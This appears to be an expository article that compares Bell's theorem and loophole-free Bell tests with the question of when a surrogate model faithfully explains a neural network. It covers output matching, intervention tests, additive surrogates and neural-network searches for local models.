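Two other groups used photons, which are easier to produce in large numbers but easier to lose. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues reported their experiment in Vienna in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (2015). Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues reported theirs, conducted mainly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (2015). Both groups used an inequality that counts "no detection" as a result.

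For some values of λ, both detectors fire at settings a and b. For any such λ, if the right detector would not fire at b′, then only the left one fires at a and b′. If the left detector would not fire at a′, then only the right one fires at a′ and b. Otherwise, both fire at a′ and b′. So in any local model, the probability that both fire at a and b cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of these three events. Giustina and colleagues define J as the first probability minus this sum, so J is never positive in a local model. Shalm and colleagues counted how often each of the four events occurred. In a local model, both detectors firing at a and b should account for at most half of these events on average.

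| Experiment | Most that a local model allows | Measured | Probability of so strong a violation under any local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hensen and colleagues | S = 2 | S = 2.42 ± 0.20 | at most 0.039 |
| Giustina and colleagues | J = 0 | J = 7.27 × 10⁻⁶ | at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Shalm and colleagues | 50% of counted events | 52.6% (6,378 of 12,127) | at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Delft result comes from only 245 trials, so by itself it is modest evidence. The Vienna value of J is tiny because most laser pulses produced no pair, but the experiment ran a million pulses a second for almost an hour. The figure for Shalm and colleagues allows for slightly predictable settings and would otherwise be 5.9 × 10⁻⁹. The Delft group later repeated the test with the same setup, and its paper, *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), notes that single rubidium atoms had shown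 first signs of a violation before the end of 2015. Giustina and colleagues point out that when the probability is as small as theirs, an undiscovered equipment fault is a greater worry than chance. Three groups with different equipment are unlikely to share the same fault.

### Discarding undetected pairs

Local models can still reproduce the quantum correlations if an experiment breaks one of the theorem's other assumptions. Philip Pearle published such a model in 1970. Gill (2015), in *Pearle's Hidden-Variable Model Revisited*, corrected an error in Pearle's formulas and found a simpler recipe:

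1. Give the pair a hidden unit vector u, which is equally likely to point anywhere.
2. Pick a number V at random between 1 and 4, and calculate a threshold s = 2/√V − 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. The left detector fires only if the size of u·a is at least s. The result is then sign(u·a).
4. The right detector fires only if the size of u·b is at least s. The result is then −sign(u·b).
5. Discard the pair unless both detectors fire.

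This is the sign model with missing data, and the correlation among the remaining pairs is exactly −cos θ. In Gill's simulation of a million pairs, the correlation was within 0.0024 of the cosine at every angle.

The model works because the detectors tend to miss the pairs that would make its results differ from those of quantum mechanics. A detector usually misses a particle when u is nearly at right angles to the setting, because the size of u·a is then small. When the two settings are close together, the sign model gives the same result on both sides only for such pairs. It gives too many matching results at small angles, and discarding the undetected pairs removes most of the surplus.

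Bell's theorem assumes that every pair gives +1 or −1 on both sides, so that all the correlations are averages over the same distribution of the hidden variable λ. In Pearle's model, some measurements give no result, and pairs with a missing result are discarded. The source always sends out the same mixture of hidden vectors, but the mixture among the remaining pairs depends on both settings. Aaronson, in *Bell inequality violation finally done right*, attributes the problem to using a single measurement both to detect a particle and to obtain its result. A surrogate would gain the same unfair advantage if it could give no answer on difficult inputs and the auditor left those inputs out of the score.

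In Pearle's model, each detector fires for only two thirds of the particles. Both fire for 67% of pairs when the settings are the same, but for only 48% when the settings are at right angles. An experimenter could notice this change, although later models of the same type avoid it. Pearle also calculated that in any such model, at least 14% of decays (the events that produce the pairs) must go undetected.

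Experimenters can therefore rule out these models by detecting enough particles. Philippe Eberhard showed that detecting just over two thirds of them can be enough, if the particles are less than maximally entangled and the equipment adds no false counts. Giustina and colleagues detected about 79% on one side and 76% on the other. Stray light raised the requirement to 72.5% for Shalm and colleagues, who detected about 75%.

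### Hidden variables correlated with the settings

The other way for a local model to pass is to let the distribution of λ depend on the settings. Hall (2010), in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations*, kept Bell's sign rules and changed only how often each λ occurs. When the settings are 45 degrees apart in the sign model, 25% of runs have λ in the two wedges that give matching results, but quantum theory requires 14.6%. In Hall's model, λ falls in those wedges with probability (1 − cos θ)/2 when the settings are an angle θ apart, so the correlation is −cos θ at every angle. Every particle is detected, and neither result depends on the distant setting.

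This model drops the assumption, called measurement independence by physicists, that the settings are independent of λ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this assumption separately and calls its failure a "conspiracy". If the source creates λ before the experimenters choose their settings, something must already have linked λ to those choices.

Hall measured how strong the link has to be. Let ρ be the distribution of λ for one pair of settings and ρ′ its distribution for another. The integral of |ρ − ρ′| is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no values of λ in common. Hall calls its largest value over all choices of settings M. For his model,

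M = 2(√2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.276,

which is about 14% of the maximum. (This has nothing to do with Pearle's 14%, which is a share of undetected decays.) Suppose that someone sees λ and has to guess which of two equally likely pairs of settings the experimenters are using. Even for the two pairs that are easiest to tell apart, the guess would be right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

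Hall also found that a local model with a given M can reach S = 2 + 3M, up to the maximum of 4. An M of about 0.276 gives 2√2, so a local model of the singlet state needs an M of at least that much. *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (2015) measures the correlation between the settings and λ in bits, and reports that less than one fifteenth of a bit is enough. Giving up determinism instead requires a much larger change. According to *Relaxed Bell inequalities and Kochen-Specker theorems* (2011), if a model keeps measurement independence and allows no signalling, almost every result must be a 50:50 chance, even for someone who knows λ. Physicists still propose new models in which the settings are correlated with λ, such as the family in Arroyo's *A Family of Local Deterministic Models for Singlet Quantum State Correlations* (2024).

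Experiments can make such a link harder to believe but cannot exclude it. In the 2015 tests, each side chose its settings too late for any signal from the creation of the entangled pair to influence the choice. Shalm and colleagues combined random bits from lasers with bits from films, television shows and the digits of π. A local model that relied on such a link would have had to predict the combined output before each trial. Statistical tests of the settings cannot rule out the link either, because a sequence can pass them and still be predictable to someone who knows how it was generated.

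Carl Brans, who published a local model with fully predetermined settings in 1988, argued that if every event has a cause, the settings have causes too, and there is no reason to assume that those causes are unrelated to λ. But a shared past does not explain why laser noise and old films should both be linked to λ in just the way that gives a cosine. The link in Hall's model is small, but that does not make such a coincidence any more likely. Giustina and colleagues mention a proposal to choose settings using light from distant cosmic sources, so that any link would have to go back billions of years.

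## Four degrees of agreement between a surrogate and a network

Bell's model of one particle matches quantum theory at every measurement setting, while his sign model of a pair of particles matches it only at some settings. Reports that a surrogate "matches" a network can refer to equally different degrees of agreement, and some cover the steps inside the network as well as its outputs.

### The four claims

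Let f be the network, s the surrogate and D the tested distribution. Someone who says that s matches f could mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. Same outputs on the tested distribution. For a random input x from D, s(x) = f(x) with probability 1.
2. Same outputs on a wider stated domain. For every x in a set W, s(x) = f(x). W contains the inputs that D can produce and others besides.
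3. Same response to changes. The outputs on W match, and they still match after every change on a stated list. A change can alter the input, or it can set a part of the network to a new value and the matching part of the surrogate to the corresponding value.
4. Same internal steps. At a stated level of description, every intermediate value in the surrogate has a counterpart in the network, and both compute it by the same rule from matching earlier values. This is mechanistic faithfulness.

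In practice, researchers allow a small error or a low rate of disagreement instead of requiring exact equality. The order of strength also holds only if claims 2 to 4 cover the same inputs. If they do, a surrogate that follows the same steps as the network also responds the same way to a change in any matched part, because identical rules turn identical changed values into identical outputs. Agreement on W already covers altered inputs that are still in W, but it doesn't cover changes to parts of the network, since two models with the same outputs can have different parts.

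| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What one can then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on D | A random sample from D with few or no mismatches | The network's output on further inputs from D |
| Same outputs on W | A check of every input in W, or a proof that covers them all | Its output on any input in W, however rare |
| Same response to changes | Making each listed change in both models and comparing the outputs | What the network will do after one of those changes |
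| Same internal steps | Comparing the intermediate values and the rules that link them | The effect of changes to matched parts that nobody has tried |

The auditor's 10,000 matches support only the first row, so she cannot use them to predict what the network will do after an engineer removes one of its parts.

One mismatch refutes an exact claim about W, but confirming the claim requires covering all of W. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note the same imbalance in a related test of whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. A few bad cases are enough to fail the test, but confirming a pass could require checking the entire input space.

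### Two ways to multiply

Georg Lange, who works on transcoders, gives the example of two models that correctly multiply any two numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method. To multiply 23 by 14, the first adds 23 repeatedly, getting 23, 46, 69 and so on up to 322. The second works out 4 × 23 = 92 and 10 × 23 = 230, then adds them. The two procedures agree on every pair of positive whole numbers, so even agreement on every possible input does not show that two models follow the same steps.

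Intervening on the intermediate values can also fail to reveal the difference. Both procedures produce 92 and 230 along the way. If someone changes the 92 to 93, both give 323. If someone replaces the 230 with 0, both give 92. Any change to just one of these two numbers has the same effect on both outputs, so changing one number at a time would never distinguish the procedures. But if someone replaces both numbers with 0, the school method gives 0, while repeated addition still gives 92 because it adds 23 four more times after the 230 is replaced. The outputs differ because repeated addition builds the 230 from the 92, while the school method computes the two independently.

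Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This example contradicts that assumption. The problem also arises in trained networks. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms causally aligned with the same network, meaning that each algorithm's states corresponded to states of the network under intervention. Agreement on the interventions tried can therefore leave more than one possible account of what the network is doing.

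The more detailed a comparison is, the fewer different algorithms can pass it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms as the standard example of reaching one result by different steps. He points out that two sorting algorithms whose entire memory matched after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The two multiplication procedures share a couple of numbers, but they would fail that test almost at once.

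Whether two systems follow "the same steps" also depends on how finely one describes the steps. A program that sorts a list in ascending order and one that sorts it in descending order both "sort, then compare", but they move different numbers at different times. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting. They coded each procedure as a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and generated 100 variants of each. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96% of the time.

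They then scored pairs of procedures from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pairs whose networks were harder to tell apart using only their internal values. Variants of the same procedure scored high. Pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and sorting paired with counting averaged 0.01. Mechanistic faithfulness thus comes in degrees, and a claim about it means little without a level of description. Sun and Toneva argue that defining "same algorithm" without such a level leads to absurd results.

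### The same answer with different probabilities

Suppose the loan network gives an application a 51% probability of approval and the surrogate gives it 99%. Both approve it at a threshold of 50%, so their outputs agree if the output is the label, but not if it is the probability. If the bank raises the threshold to 60%, the network refuses the application and the surrogate still approves it. Agreement on labels at one threshold therefore doesn't show that the two will agree at another.

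Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found this weakness in tests of a popular kind of explanation for image classifiers, which explains labels using concepts such as object parts. Earlier tests that used a surrogate scored it only on the predicted or correct class, ignoring errors on the others. Kumar and Ahuja score every class. They call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate that uses it reproduces the model's outputs for every input, which is the second claim with W as large as possible. They also say that faithful explanations represent the model's internal computation, but the multiplication example shows that matching every output does not guarantee this.

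### Eleven language models and 3,270 questions

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta wanted to know whether a model with open internals can stand in for one that outsiders can use only through an interface. They compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, none of them trained to imitate another. They measured how closely the models agreed in their probabilities and in their responses to changed inputs.

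The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark in which each prompt has a passage and a question to answer with "true" or "false". For each prompt, the team recorded a model's log-odds, the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false". A positive value means the model favours "true", and a larger value means it does so more strongly. The team then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage, the question or the instructions, and recorded how much each of the 27,516 deletions shifted the log-odds.

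Each of the 55 pairs of models has two scores, both values of r², the square of the correlation coefficient. Prediction fidelity is r² for the log-odds, and attribution fidelity is r² for the shifts. r² is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Prompts included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
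|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

In the first row, models appear to agree much more on the answers than on the sentences those answers depend on. Random variation between runs does not explain the gap, because the models reproduce their own shifts well enough that attribution fidelity could have reached at least 0.913 for any pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences widened the gap, to 0.719 against 0.168.

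The other rows show that much of the gap comes from pooling prompts whose answer is "true" with prompts whose answer is "false". Suppose two models both give log-odds near +5 for the first group and near −5 for the second, with independent random scatter of about 1. If the groups are the same size, r² is 0.92 over all prompts but 0 within either group. The high score comes only from both models separating "true" from "false". Holding the correct answer fixed removes this contribution, so prediction fidelity drops. Attribution fidelity stays at about 0.43 because a shift is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, and anything a model adds to all "true" prompts cancels out.

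When both models are right, their log-odds have the same sign, so prediction fidelity measures only how similar their confidence in the correct answer is, and that similarity is low. The narrower range of values lowers r² further. Attribution fidelity rises, probably in part because deleting the question pushes a model away from the answer it gave, so two models that gave the same answer move in the same direction.

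This reversal is possible even if responding to changes in the same way is the stronger claim. If two models have equal log-odds on every full and shortened prompt, their shifts must also be equal. Shifts can also match when two models' log-odds differ by the same amount on a full prompt and its shortened versions, and r² ignores differences in scale. These scores therefore need not follow the order of the exact claims, and a high attribution score does not imply a high prediction score.

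Similar internals were also poor evidence. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each part of the text, across the five open models. The median r² between models was 0.904, yet one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's shifts. This comparison is a little unfair because shifts can be negative and attention cannot, but attention still explained only about 20% of the variation in the size of the shifts.

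A stand-in works well on some prompts, which the averages don't show. The team selected the third of prompts on which a single passage sentence most strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. On 82% of these, the most influential sentence for Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o, compared with 47% of the rest. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models would agree on the sentence.

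When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the match was only 40–49%, even on prompts where Qwen's answer had strong support. An open model that answered correctly would give an auditor little help in finding out why a closed model made a mistake.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

All four claims compare the surrogate with the network, not with the world. Eshbaugh made both comparisons for networks that predict a number.

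He fits a linear surrogate g to the network's outputs and calculates a "linearity score",

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

The score, λ, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if g does only as well as always predicting the network's average output. As a check, he trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x), a curve that no straight line fits well. The network explained 98% of the variance in the data, and λ was −0.01, close to the expected 0.

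On records of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely, with a λ of 0.92, but it explained only 67% of the variance in the real costs. The network explained 87%, and a plain linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs explained 78%.

Part of this result follows from the surrogate being linear. No linear surrogate can predict costs better than the best linear model, so none can reproduce what the network gains by being nonlinear. That gain must lie in the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses. The further drop from 78% to 67% is harder to explain. If the network predicted the right average cost for every input, the best linear fits to the network and to the costs would be identical. If both fits used least squares on the same records, an 11-point drop would mean that simple linear errors made up most of the 13% that the network left unexplained.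 Training should easily remove such errors, so the two fits probably differed in their method or data. The warning about fidelity holds either way, but the size of the second drop may not carry over to other cases.

Eshbaugh's other test used house prices in California. He trained a network on the middle 80% of homes by income and then tried it on the poorest and richest tenths:

- In the poorest tenth, λ fell to 0.289.
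- In the middle range and in the richest tenth it was nearly the same, about 0.65.

In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the richest tenth it was 0.086 lower, because the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. The fidelity score did not show that the surrogate had become the better predictor.

### Whether steps matter when the outputs are right

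Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate has failed if it matches the network's output on every input but computes it by different steps. Some care about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, a shortcut in the surrogate is a reason to look for inputs on which it diverges from the network, and if there are none, nothing is wrong with the surrogate. Lange, by contrast, holds that faithfulness is a stronger claim than matching on new inputs, because a replacement model is meant to teach people how the original network solved the task.

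The dispute matters in practice because *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes surrogates that match a network's behaviour while replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a view like Lange's into their definition of the field. They require its explanations of neural networks to be causal and mechanistic, among other things, so a surrogate that only matched outputs would not qualify.

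The multiplication example narrows the disagreement. The two procedures give the same output for every pair of numbers, but altering their intermediate values can reveal a difference. Engineers alter networks too, for example by retraining them or removing parts. Anyone who wants to predict what a modified network will do therefore needs more than matching outputs, even if prediction is all they care about.

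Mechanism can also be evidence about outputs when W is too large to check input by input, as it is for most networks. If the surrogate and the network use the same steps, their outputs will match wherever those steps apply. A surrogate with a different mechanism may generalize differently beyond the tested distribution, which is part of Olah's concern about transcoders. So someone who cares only about outputs still has a reason to study the steps, though a weaker one when W is small enough to check completely.

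The remaining reason to demand the one true mechanism is the value of understanding for its own sake, but several algorithms can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the question of whether an explanation needs to be unique. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather have researchers establish for which tasks, and in which regions of the input space, an explanation is faithful enough to use. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work whose progress it can measure on test tasks.

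People who agree to test how a network responds to changes must still choose which changes to make. Suppose a network refuses every applicant with a low income or a missed payment, and "low income" is offered as the explanation for refusing an applicant with both. If a tester removes all the other information, the network still refuses, so low income is sufficient. If the tester removes the low income instead, the network still refuses because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails this test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

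They argue that neither test is correct in general and that the choice depends on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. An applicant who reads "low income" may conclude that a higher income would have changed the decision, which is false in this example.

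## How far Bell's models and surrogate explanations correspond

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a higher income would not have helped the applicant with the missed payment, but it would have changed the decision for someone who had never missed one. If Bell's models are a good guide to surrogates, interactions between inputs correspond to the correlations between two particles in his theorem.

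The comparison is an analogy, and Bell's theorem by itself implies nothing about how well surrogates imitate networks. The analogy is useful only where the two subjects share some mathematics, so each correspondence between them needs checking.

### Matching the parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as surrogates and describes any interpretability method by three choices: which questions to ask about the system, which explanations to admit, and how to measure the mismatch. Bell's problem involves the same choices. The questions are measurements at chosen settings, the admissible explanations are local models, and the mismatch is the difference between two correlations. The other parts pair up like this:

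| Bell's problem | Surrogate explanation |
|---|---|
| Quantum statistics | The network |
| Settings | Inputs |
| Locality | The restriction that makes a surrogate readable |
| Results on a single particle | Outputs on the tested inputs |
| Correlations between two particles | Interactions between inputs |

Some of these pairs are poor matches. In a local model, the hidden variable λ makes results vary from run to run. A network like the auditor's always gives the same output for the same input, so its surrogate has no random variation to reproduce and no part that corresponds to λ.

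Locality and readability are also different kinds of restriction. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen expected any complete theory to be local, so physicists learn something surprising about nature if no local model reproduces the data. Nobody expects a trained network to be additive or to fit into a short decision tree, so if no additive function fits the auditor's network, she can try another class of functions.

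Single-particle results correspond to tested inputs only when the surrogate's restriction happens not to limit how well it can match the network on those inputs. Locality does not limit a model of one particle, because there is no distant setting that could affect the result. A surrogate's restriction can likewise have no effect on its fit to a set of test inputs, as a network with two inputs shows.

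### An additive surrogate that fails on one input

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 1 or −1, and outputs their product, which is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. It can do this with two hidden units, one computing max(0, x1 + x2) and the other max(0, −x1 − x2). The output is their sum minus 1.

An additive function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so it cannot express an interaction. The surrogate x1 + x2 − 1 is additive, and it matches the network on three of the four possible inputs:

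| x1 | x2 | Network | Surrogate | Network minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

A tester who starts from (1, 1) and changes at most one input sees only the first three rows. Researchers often test this way. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, deleted one sentence at a time from their prompts. On these rows, the surrogate can also be sensibly read as a rule that changing either input to −1 lowers the output by 2. Under that rule, changing both lowers the output by 4, but in the network the second change undoes the first.

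The surrogate also correctly describes how the network computes its output on the three tested inputs. For these inputs, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the second hidden unit outputs 0 and the network adds the inputs and subtracts 1. The second unit is active only at (−1, −1), where the first outputs 0.

The failure of one additive surrogate does not rule out the others. To test them all at once, write any additive function as g(x1, x2) = u(x1) + v(x2), with any constant included in u, and calculate

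I(g) = g(1, 1) − g(1, −1) − g(−1, 1) + g(−1, −1).

Each of the values u(1), u(−1), v(1) and v(−1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so I(g) is 0 for every additive function g. For the network, the same quantity is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The same combination of the four errors must therefore equal 4. That would be impossible if all four errors were smaller than 1, so every additive surrogate is wrong by at least 1 on some input. The constant function 0 is wrong by exactly 1 on all four inputs, so no additive function has a smaller largest error.

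I(g) must be 0 for an additive surrogate, so one that matches the network on the first three rows must give −3 on the fourth, an error of 4.

Adding the fourth input to the test helps little if that input is rare. Suppose that (−1, −1) makes up one test input in a thousand and the other three are equally common. The smallest mean squared error an additive surrogate can achieve is then 0.016. That surrogate accounts for 98% of the variance in the network's output but is still wrong by 3.96 at (−1, −1).

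### Comparison with Bell's bound

Like the CHSH argument, this test combines four values using plus and minus signs and limits a whole class of models without fitting any of them. In both cases, dividing the gap by four gives an error that every model in the class must equal or exceed on at least one of the four values. This error is 4/4 = 1 for additive surrogates and 0.83/4, or about 0.207, for local models of the singlet state.

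However, the two restrictions rule out different things. No additive surrogate can match the network's function, but the function is among the simplest for a local model to reproduce. Suppose we read the network's four outputs as correlations, with x1 as the setting on the left and x2 as the setting on the right. In the local model, the left particle gives the result x1 and the right particle gives x2, so the product of the results is x1·x2. The CHSH quantity is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which is within the limit.

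Additive correlations always have a local model. Suppose g is additive and, like a correlation, takes only values between −1 and 1. Because I(g) is 0, g(−1, −1) equals g(1, −1) + g(−1, 1) − g(1, 1). Substituting this into the CHSH quantity leaves 2g(1, 1), which is at most 2 in absolute value. The same substitution gives the same bound whichever term has the minus sign, so g satisfies all eight CHSH inequalities and, by Fine's theorem, has a local model.

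Additivity is thus a much stricter requirement than locality. In Bell's sign model, the correlation depends on the angle between the two settings, so the settings interact even though the model is local. At the four settings that give the largest quantum violation, I is 1 for the sign model and 1.41 for quantum theory, so an additive rule would fit neither.

### The argument from the analogy

Someone who wanted to carry Bell's conclusion over to surrogates might argue as follows:

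1. A readable surrogate comes from a restricted class, and no member of that class matches the network on every input.
2. When a surrogate diverges from the network, the restriction is the reason, so a better fit within the class would not help.
3. Only a comparison of outputs can reveal the divergence, just as only measurement results can count against a hidden-variable model.
4. One can work out in advance which inputs will reveal it, as Bell did for settings 45 degrees apart.

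Each of these premises has exceptions common enough to matter. If the premises always held, a surrogate with a perfect test score would be certain to fail on inputs that people could name beforehand.

Many surrogate classes do contain the network. A decision tree with four leaves reproduces x1·x2 exactly, and so does an additive function with one extra term for the product. Any function of n inputs that are each 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, so a class that allows all the products contains every network on such inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that people who build surrogates for simulations often choose flexible classes, such as neural networks, over simple formulas. It also warns that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model.

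Surrogates from a richer class are usually harder to read. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible products, one for each subset of the inputs. A tree that computes the product of 20 inputs has to test all 20 on every path, because changing any one of them reverses the output, so it needs 1,048,576 leaves. An auditor who insists on a tree she can read therefore still can't have one that computes this product, but that impossibility comes from her limit on size, whereas Bell's theorem holds however complicated λ is.

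Surrogate methods often trade simplicity against fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) writes the general problem as minimizing the surrogate's mismatch with the original model plus a penalty for complexity. If the penalty is small enough, the method can accept a longer surrogate that matches better. A physicist who insists on full locality cannot make a comparable trade.

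The second premise is wrong because a bad fit, like that of the obvious rule for a single particle, doesn't mean that a good fit is impossible. Explanations of networks can also fit badly when a better fit is possible. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explanation methods on models whose correct explanations they could calculate. Each method lists one contribution per feature, and the contributions add up to an estimate of the model's output. Carmichael and Scheirer could calculate the correct contributions because each model was also a sum of separate parts.

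For one such model of credit data, the cosine distance between the listed contributions and the correct ones was 0.949 for LIME and 0.003 for SHAP, which estimates how far each feature moves the output from its average. (The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.) Both explanations had the same additive form, so that form cannot be why LIME did badly. Restrictions still mattered elsewhere in the study, where all five methods got worse on 2,000 artificial models as the models had more interactions and as more features took part in each.

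The third premise is incomplete because people can inspect a network. Nobody has access to λ in a Bell experiment, but anyone with the network's weights can read every value it computes. In the example, an inspector would find a hidden unit that gave 0 on all three tested inputs. She could then look for an input that activates it and would soon find (−1, −1). Inspection therefore provides evidence that is unavailable in Bell's problem, although it is much harder with billions of weights and impossible for outsiders when a company offers its model only through an interface.

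Physicists are better off on the fourth premise, because quantum theory gives the correlation −cos θ for every angle, so Bell could find where local models fail without running an experiment. A network's weights also determine its outputs, but in general the only way to learn its output on a new input is to run it. The first three rows of the table determine an additive surrogate's output at (−1, −1) but not the network's, since those rows are compatible with a network that computes x1 + x2 − 1 everywhere.

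The argument is still useful if a class of surrogates has a test like I and someone runs the network on the inputs the test needs. A few outputs can then rule out every surrogate in the class, and the auditor can stop refitting and choose a richer class. The test takes four runs for two input variables. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs to check, and the result for each pair can depend on the values of the other 18.

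### Neural networks trained as local models

Physicists have also used neural networks as surrogates for quantum experiments, restricting the networks to local models and fitting them to the quantum data. This work shows how hard it is to tell whether a poor fit means that no local model can match the data or only that the network failed to find one that does.

Kriváchy, Cai and colleagues introduced the method in *A neural network oracle for quantum nonlocality problems in networks* (2019). They studied the triangle, an arrangement of three separate sources and three measuring stations in which each source sends something to two of the stations. Each station always makes the same measurement and gives one of four results. In a local model, each source sends a random number, and each station computes its result from the two numbers it receives.

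They built a neural network with three separate blocks, one for each station, and connected each block only to the two random numbers its station would receive. The network is therefore a local model whatever its weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities of all the combined results as close as possible to the quantum probabilities. A close match shows that some local model comes at least that close to the quantum probabilities.

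One test of the method used a case with a known answer, a singlet pair with added noise placed inside the triangle. If a fraction v of the signal survives the noise, every correlation is multiplied by v. The CHSH quantity is then 2.83v, which exceeds 2 only if v is greater than 1/√2, or about 0.71. The neural network matched the data up to this value of v, and its fit grew steadily worse above it.

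When it is not known whether a local model exists, a poor match can mean either that there is none or that training failed to find one, as Girardin, Massi Rashidi and colleagues point out in *A versatile neural-network toolbox for testing Bell locality in networks* (2026). They repeated one of the earlier tests on a different set of triangle data. The earlier networks had stopped matching at a v of about 0.89, which suggested that no local model existed above that value. With better training, the match held up to about 0.99. The locality requirement was just as strict, so the earlier misfits between those values were failures of fitting. Other researchers had already proved that no local model exists at 0.9945 or above, so only a narrow range remains undecided.

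The main improvement was to adjust the number of random samples during training, so that sampling error did not obscure the remaining mismatch. Girardin and colleagues also found bigger mismatches as they added stations to the arrangement. They suspect that local models fail more often in larger arrangements, but cannot rule out that larger neural networks are just harder to train.

*Experimental genuine quantum nonlocality in the triangle network* (2024) used a neural network to search for a local model of laboratory measurements. The closest model it found was at a distance of 0.0230 ± 0.0027 from the data, well above zero. This failed search is weaker evidence against local models than a violated Bell inequality, which would also rule out models that nobody has tried.

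Relaxing the restriction can remove the failure. *Quantum-informed learning of genuine network nonlocality beyond idealized resources* (2025) gave the stations in a triangle some shared randomness, a common random draw that the separate sources don't allow. The search found no model with shared randomness of size 1, 2 or 3, but it did from size 4 upward. *Neural Network Approach to the Simulation of Entangled States* (Sidajaya, Lim and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary entangled pairs and let one side send the other a single yes-or-no message. It found evidence that this one bit is enough to imitate the standard spin measurements on any partially entangled pair of qubits. Locality is like other surrogate restrictions in this respect, but physicists have strong reasons not to loosen it.

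### CHSH values for networks that learn two tasks

Other researchers have calculated the CHSH quantity from the outputs of neural networks. The most careful attempt is *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which investigates when a network's hidden layer is too small to serve several tasks at once.

Wu and colleagues' smallest experiment uses four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. The left side has two tasks, which take the place of settings. It either copies x1 or reports whether x1 and x2 differ (XOR). The right side has the same two tasks for x3 and x4. For each of the four pairs of tasks, they trained a separate network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for each side. They scored each output +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, then averaged the product of the two scores over all 16 combinations of input values. These averages take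 the place of the four correlations. The table gives their means over 100 training runs.

| Hidden units | Copy and copy | Copy and XOR | XOR and copy | XOR and XOR | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 ± 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 ± 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 ± 0.16 |
| 7 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |

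With seven or more hidden units, every network is always right, so all four averages are 1 and S = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. With three hidden units, the networks usually compute one XOR correctly but often fail at two. This lowers the last average, which S subtracts, so S rises above 2.

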